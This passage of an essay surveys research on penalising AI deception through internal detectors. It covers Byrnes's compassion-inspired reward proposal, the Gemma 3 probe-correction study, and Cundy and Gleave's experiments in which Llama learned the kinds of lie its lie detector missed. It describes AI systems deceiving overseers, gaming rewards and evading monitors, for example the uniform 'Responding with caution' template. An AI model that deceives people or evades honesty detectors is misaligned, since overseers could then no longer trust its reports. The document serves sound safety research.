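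Byrnes was thinking mainly of future AI that learns as brains do, but he thought the argument would apply equally to language models if most of their ability came from reinforcement learning. One critic replied that overseers need not be perfect; they only need to be good enough that the AI cannot systematically exploit their mistakes. Byrnes answered that he was describing what the AI would do if it were sure it wouldn't be caught, not predicting that it would get the chance. The critic also noted that rewards usually cover a short period, so training should not favour schemes that pay off much later. Byrnes thought this would not limit a brain-like AI, since a ten-year-old can follow a 30-year career plan.

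His alternative is inspired by compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is too far away to see. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to beliefs. An AI's reward could similarly depend on whether the AI believed it was deceiving someone, so it would be penalized even for a lie that nobody else could detect.

A commenter objected that the AI might learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity, turning "don't get caught lying" into "don't get caught thinking about it". Byrnes partly agreed. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) accepts that training an ordinary language model this way is almost certainly a very bad idea. The penalty can change the same internal activity that the detector reads, so training can remove the signs of deception without removing the deception.

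He thinks a brain-like design could avoid this by updating beliefs and desires separately. When the apricot machine considers hiding the bruise, its belief system predicts that the woman will be deceived, and its desire system scores the plan. The penalty lowers that score. Only prediction errors change the belief, so the penalty cannot directly make the machine less aware that it is deceiving her.

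In a later note, Byrnes added that if the machine happens to think of a deception that the detector misses, the reward will still make it more likely to repeat that deception. One commenter suggested applying the penalty only to the parts of a network that hold desires, though nobody knows whether current networks have such parts. Another doubted that the brain has any such mechanism for something as complicated as caring about other people's mental states.

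### Training against a detector

Two experiments have measured what happens when probes help to supply the reward, and their results differed. Probes are small classifiers that learn to recognise something, such as a false claim, from a network's internal activity.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to withdraw or correct its own false claims. The probes learned from labels provided by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model with web search. They then scored each correction by reading the activity of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model in training could not alter the activity the probes read.

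The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims. Of this reduction, 35 percentage points came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, 13 from the corrections themselves, and 10 from the model making fewer false claims. The probes remained just as useful when they read the trained model, which suggests that it had not learned to evade them. With 256 candidate corrections, choosing by the probes also beat choosing by Gemma's ratings of its own corrections by nearly 15 points. Gemma's internal activity therefore held information about the quality of the corrections that its stated ratings did not convey.

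This was a favourable case because Gemini could look up the facts, so the probes did not learn from mistaken supervisors, and because training lasted only 360 steps. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the model might learn to evade the probes with more training.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) simulated evaluators who valued a true answer at 1, a lie caught by a lie detector at −1 and an undetected lie at 2. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting preferences, which gave it an incentive to lie. The training either rewarded answers the model generated or used fixed pairs of answers.

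| How the model learned | Lies the detector caught when labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| From its own answers | 95% | 8% |
| From its own answers | 57% | 93% |
| From fixed pairs | 82% | 15% |

If the detector catches a share p of lies, a lie chosen at random is worth 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p on average, which is more than the truth only if p is below one third. Yet models that learned from their own answers lied more than 85% of the time once the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, because they had found the kinds of lie that it missed.

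With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty for drifting away from an honest starting model brought lying close to zero, while a weak penalty left about 90% of answers as undetected lies. At the weakest setting, every answer followed one template that began "Responding with caution". Here too the detector read the original model's activity, so the trained model evaded it through wording alone and didn't have to disguise its own activity.

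The detector's output had become another proximal signal. Training against any internal detector can have this effect, because the reward depends on the detector's output, and so on honesty only as far as the detector is accurate. Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch over 90% of lies, plus a separate detector, not used in training, to check whether the model has adapted to the first.

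That check works only if the model still represents the truth in a form that a new detector can read. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that retraining the detector during training, perhaps every 100 steps, is more dangerous than keeping it fixed. A model that keeps evading new versions may end up with internal activity that no simple detector can interpret, whereas developers who train against a fixed detector can probably still build a new one afterwards. The essay acknowledges that regular retraining would probably make the method more effective, so developers would have a reason to choose the more dangerous version.
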